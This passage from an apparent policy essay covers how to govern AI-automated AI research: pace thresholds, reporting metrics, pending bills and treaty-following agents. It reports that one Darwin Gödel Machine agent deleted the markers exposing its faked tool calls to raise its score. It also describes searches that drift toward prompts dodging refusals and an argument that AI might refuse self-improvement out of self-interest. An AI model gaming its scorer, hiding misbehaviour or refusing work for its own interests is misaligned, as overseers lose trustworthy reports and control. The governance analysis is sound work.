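A rule can identify dangerous automation by measuring how much AI speeds up research overall, rather than by judging individual edits. Anthropic tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The company's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that progress does not yet meet this test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a category for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level when it helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

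The hospital could never trigger such a rule, so the rule largely avoids being too broad. A developer's search for a coding harness would count only to the extent that the harness sped up the developer's research.

A doubling is a demanding test, though. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, discuss Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

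$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a better harness lets agents do 40% of a developer's research work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the agents did their share $p$ instantly, the overall speedup $S$ could not exceed $1/(1-p)$, so a doubling requires AI to speed up at least half the work, and a fivefold gain requires at least 80%. A developer could therefore fully automate almost half its research and remain below Anthropic's threshold. The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that the amount of work stays the same and that nobody does the slow part in parallel with the fast part. But it shows why a developer would probably reach a threshold on autonomy, such as OpenAI's High level, well before a threshold on pace.

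Toner and colleagues consider other patterns besides Amdahl's law. In one, AI takes over task after task until progress is 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as fast. In another, progress is rapid but people remain central because human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Early on, a developer might see the same modest speed-up under any of the three. If AI does take over task after task, a test that requires several months of sustained acceleration could be met too late.

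The other serious objection is that developers do the measuring. Suppose a developer's models used to improve by 10 points a year on a capability scale and now improve by 20, but the developer has also tripled the number of chips it uses for experiments. To decide whether AI caused the doubling, the developer must estimate how fast its models would have improved with the extra chips and no help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, and a company that wants to avoid new safeguards has a reason to credit the chips, while one that wants to impress investors has a reason to credit AI.

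Public evidence does not settle the matter either. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out in a 2026 report that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest a new, faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Toner and colleagues found that more data might not help much. Workshop participants who expected fast progress could blame a failure on poor software tools that would soon improve, and those who expected slow progress could respond to a success by saying that only the easy tasks had been automated.

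Thresholds are worth agreeing on early. IFP suggests that specific thresholds could allow people who disagree about restrictions to compromise, since much of their dispute is about whether a dramatic acceleration is possible. Someone who thinks it is impossible gives up little by agreeing to restrictions that would apply only if it happened. Someone other than the developer would still need to check whether a threshold had been crossed, with access to the company's records of experiments and computing use.

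### Conditional pacing

Policymakers also have to decide what happens when an activity passes a threshold. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not define pacing, and IFP proposes a definition. Officials would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If an activity passed its threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for more customers, building new applications, making models safer, or preparing society for attacks that use AI.

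Pacing in this sense is much milder than what the MIRI draft proposes. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, and does not claim that current automation justifies any slowdown. Passing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources. The thresholds do not exist yet, and IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to develop them with advice from AI companies and outside evaluators. It also wants CAISI to plan how companies could move researchers and chips without going out of business. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, also notes that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. IST expects AI to improve itself partly through better tools and better coordination of agents.

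The main argument for preparing now is that a government without a plan may react badly in a crisis. IFP gives the example of a proposed ban on data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using AI for anything else. Its proposals, such as better security for model weights, are meant to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless.

Harness searches expose a weakness in this definition of pacing. It treats inference and applications as safe places to move resources, but a harness search is almost entirely inference, and its product may be an application. The hospital's search is exactly what IFP wants to encourage. But suppose a developer passes a threshold and moves 10,000 chips from training experiments to its coding product. The product team uses some of them to search for a better harness and finds one that makes the coding agent far more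 capable. This counts as moving resources from research to applications, even though the developer's own researchers can use the new agent the next day.

IFP lists scaffolding among the drivers of progress that companies should disclose, so it evidently recognizes that harnesses matter. One possible fix is to judge the work by where its results are used. The developer could sell the improved agent to hospitals and banks but would have to keep it out of its own AI research until officials had assessed it. This would be awkward to enforce, because other AI developers might buy the product too, and a company would have to keep its most skilled users on an old version of its own tool. But it would serve the rule's purpose better than a distinction between training and inference.

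Pacing also depends on what competitors do. IFP thinks the United States may be able to enforce it at home with existing technology by threatening legal action, but that this could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Enforcing it internationally would require much better verification, and harness searches are among the hardest things to verify.

### Measuring and reporting automation

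A reporting rule can be broader than a ban because a mistake does less harm. Toner and colleagues define AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including creating new tools for models to use. This clearly covers work on harnesses. The definition works well for deciding what a frontier company should count, but it would be far too broad for a criminal offence because it also covers work on the council's planning assistant.

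Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, two of which suit harness searches particularly well. The first is a list of the actions that AI systems may take at a company and the level of human approval each one needs. Such a list could show whether an agent may start a search, edit its own harness or put the winning harness into use without review. It would also make the Beijing statement's phrase about human approval somewhat more specific.

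The second is the distribution of computing power among activities. Unlike a count of training compute, the share used for internal inference should rise as more research moves to inference inside the company, but it would not reveal individual searches. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, the harness search estimated in the previous section takes about 33 hours on a single H100. A developer with 100,000 such chips could run about 260,000 of these searches in a year on 1% of its capacity, and the share used for internal inference would barely change. Even if each search took several times longer, officials could tell from this share how automated the company's research was, but not what it had found.

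Other metrics could show whether people still have control. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how often AI-written code and analyses have defects, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to undermine the research process, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. They stress that the metrics work best in combination. A company whose headcount falls may have automated some jobs or had a bad year, but automation is the likelier explanation if internal inference and the share of spending on computing both rise at the same time.

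Companies could start taking some of these measurements at little cost, but they have reasons to keep the results private. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry. The reports would cover the distribution of computing power, the share of spending that goes to computing, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems undermined the research.

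Outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, and Toner and colleagues call these releases patchy. A law could require more, but some workshop participants with government experience thought that companies shared a good deal informally and that a legal duty could put lawyers in charge of what officials hear. A fixed list of indicators could also go out of date. IFP wants companies to publish data on automation voluntarily, but wants Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks. Voluntary reporting is a weak way to learn about risks because a company that had found something dangerous would be the least likely to report it.

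According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in 2026, would require a company to report any model it uses internally that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can greatly speed up or take over work on improving advanced AI. The word "unprompted" excludes most of the searches in the earlier sections. An engineer who starts Meta-Harness has prompted the model to improve an AI system, so the company would apparently have nothing to report, however large the improvement. But the company would have to report an agent that started improving its own harness while fixing an unrelated bug.

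The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers companies' internal use of models more generally. Developers would have to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A harness search would appear in those summaries only if the developer considered it a source of catastrophic risk. IFP notes that existing laws in California and New York apply to models used internally but require no disclosures specific to automated research. Toner and colleagues warn that the European Union's AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

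### Safety research with the same tools

Any restriction on automated research could also stop work that makes AI safer. Google DeepMind researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes that monitor Gemini, and Anthropic's agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A ban on AI that improves AI would probably cover both. That would be a loss, because people may need automated help to check the growing volume of work that AI produces.

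A natural reply is to exempt safety research, as conditional pacing effectively does. But safety research and other research can use the same search program, with different tasks and a different scorer. A search for a better probe scores candidates on detecting misuse, while a search for a better coding harness scores them on solving programming tasks. An inspector who could see the tasks and the scorer could usually tell the two apart, which is easier than judging what a piece of code will do. It would therefore be sensible to exempt particular searches rather than whole teams. Otherwise a safety team could build a better proposer for its own use, and the rest of the company could borrow it.

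Some research would still be hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. A method that lets a weak model supervise a stronger one could keep future systems under control, but it could also make them more capable by improving their training. An exemption could also help capabilities more than safety. Chan and colleagues point out that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. A model that learned to hide its misbehaviour would score better on many tests, so an automated search would select for hiding it. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing AI's performance on safety and capabilities tasks, and surveying staff on both kinds of team about how much AI helps them. If automation mainly helped capabilities, officials would have a reason to narrow the exemption.

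### Agents that refuse prohibited work

The remaining option is to build the restriction into the AI system that does the research. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their operator's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The idea extends existing methods that train models to follow a written list of principles. The article mentions "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research" as one thing such a treaty could limit. The agents would have no legal duties of their own, and the article prefers to attribute their actions to the state that deployed them.

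Having the agent enforce the treaty itself is attractive for harness searches. The proposer reads the code, the failures and the scores, so it may have more information about what a search is doing than the engineer who left it running unattended. Inspectors might also need to see less of a country's secret work, which is one of the main reasons for the proposal.

However, the article deals only with agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private users, who run most of the searches described here. To reach private users, states would have to require companies to sell only treaty-following models. Developers have also released the weights of many capable models, and anyone with those weights can train the models to stop refusing.

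The agent would also need a clear rule to follow. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a harness would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence under the MIRI draft, but the agent would have to decide before writing the code. The article considers guiding it with either the general rules of treaty interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. Neither would help the agent predict how well an untested harness will work. In Lee and colleagues' search on command-line tasks, the best candidate added a list of the files and tools available on the computer, which no sensible agent would refuse to write.

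It is also hard to trust a refusal. Suppose evaluators send an agent 300 clearly prohibited requests and it refuses every one. With 95% confidence, they can conclude only that it would comply with fewer than about 1% of such requests. If the true rate were 1% and each attempt were independent, an operator who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

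A search program makes this worse because it tries many variations automatically. When a model inside the harness refuses a task, the scorer records a failure, as it would for a wrong answer. The search will therefore tend to keep prompts that avoid refusals, even if nobody intended to defeat the safeguard. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments removed the markers that exposed its faked tool calls because doing so raised its score. Developers would need to keep the treaty check outside the part of the system that the search can edit.

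An AI system might also decline to do such research out of self-interest. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people do, and that self-improvement is therefore less likely than most forecasts assume. Even if this is right, the argument may apply less to a harness search that leaves the model's weights unchanged, since the model has less reason to fear being replaced by something with different goals. A government could not rely on such refusals in any case, because the agent would stop refusing when its interests changed, whatever the treaty required.

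Refusals would be more useful for detecting prohibited searches than for preventing them. If an agent recognized and refused only 10% of the requests in such a search, and its provider reported each refusal to inspectors, a search with 60 calls to the proposer would have about a 99.8% chance of producing at least one report, assuming the refusals were independent. They would not be fully independent, since an agent that misunderstands the first request will probably misunderstand the next. Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms from lawful searches, and the method would work only when someone other than the operator runs the model.
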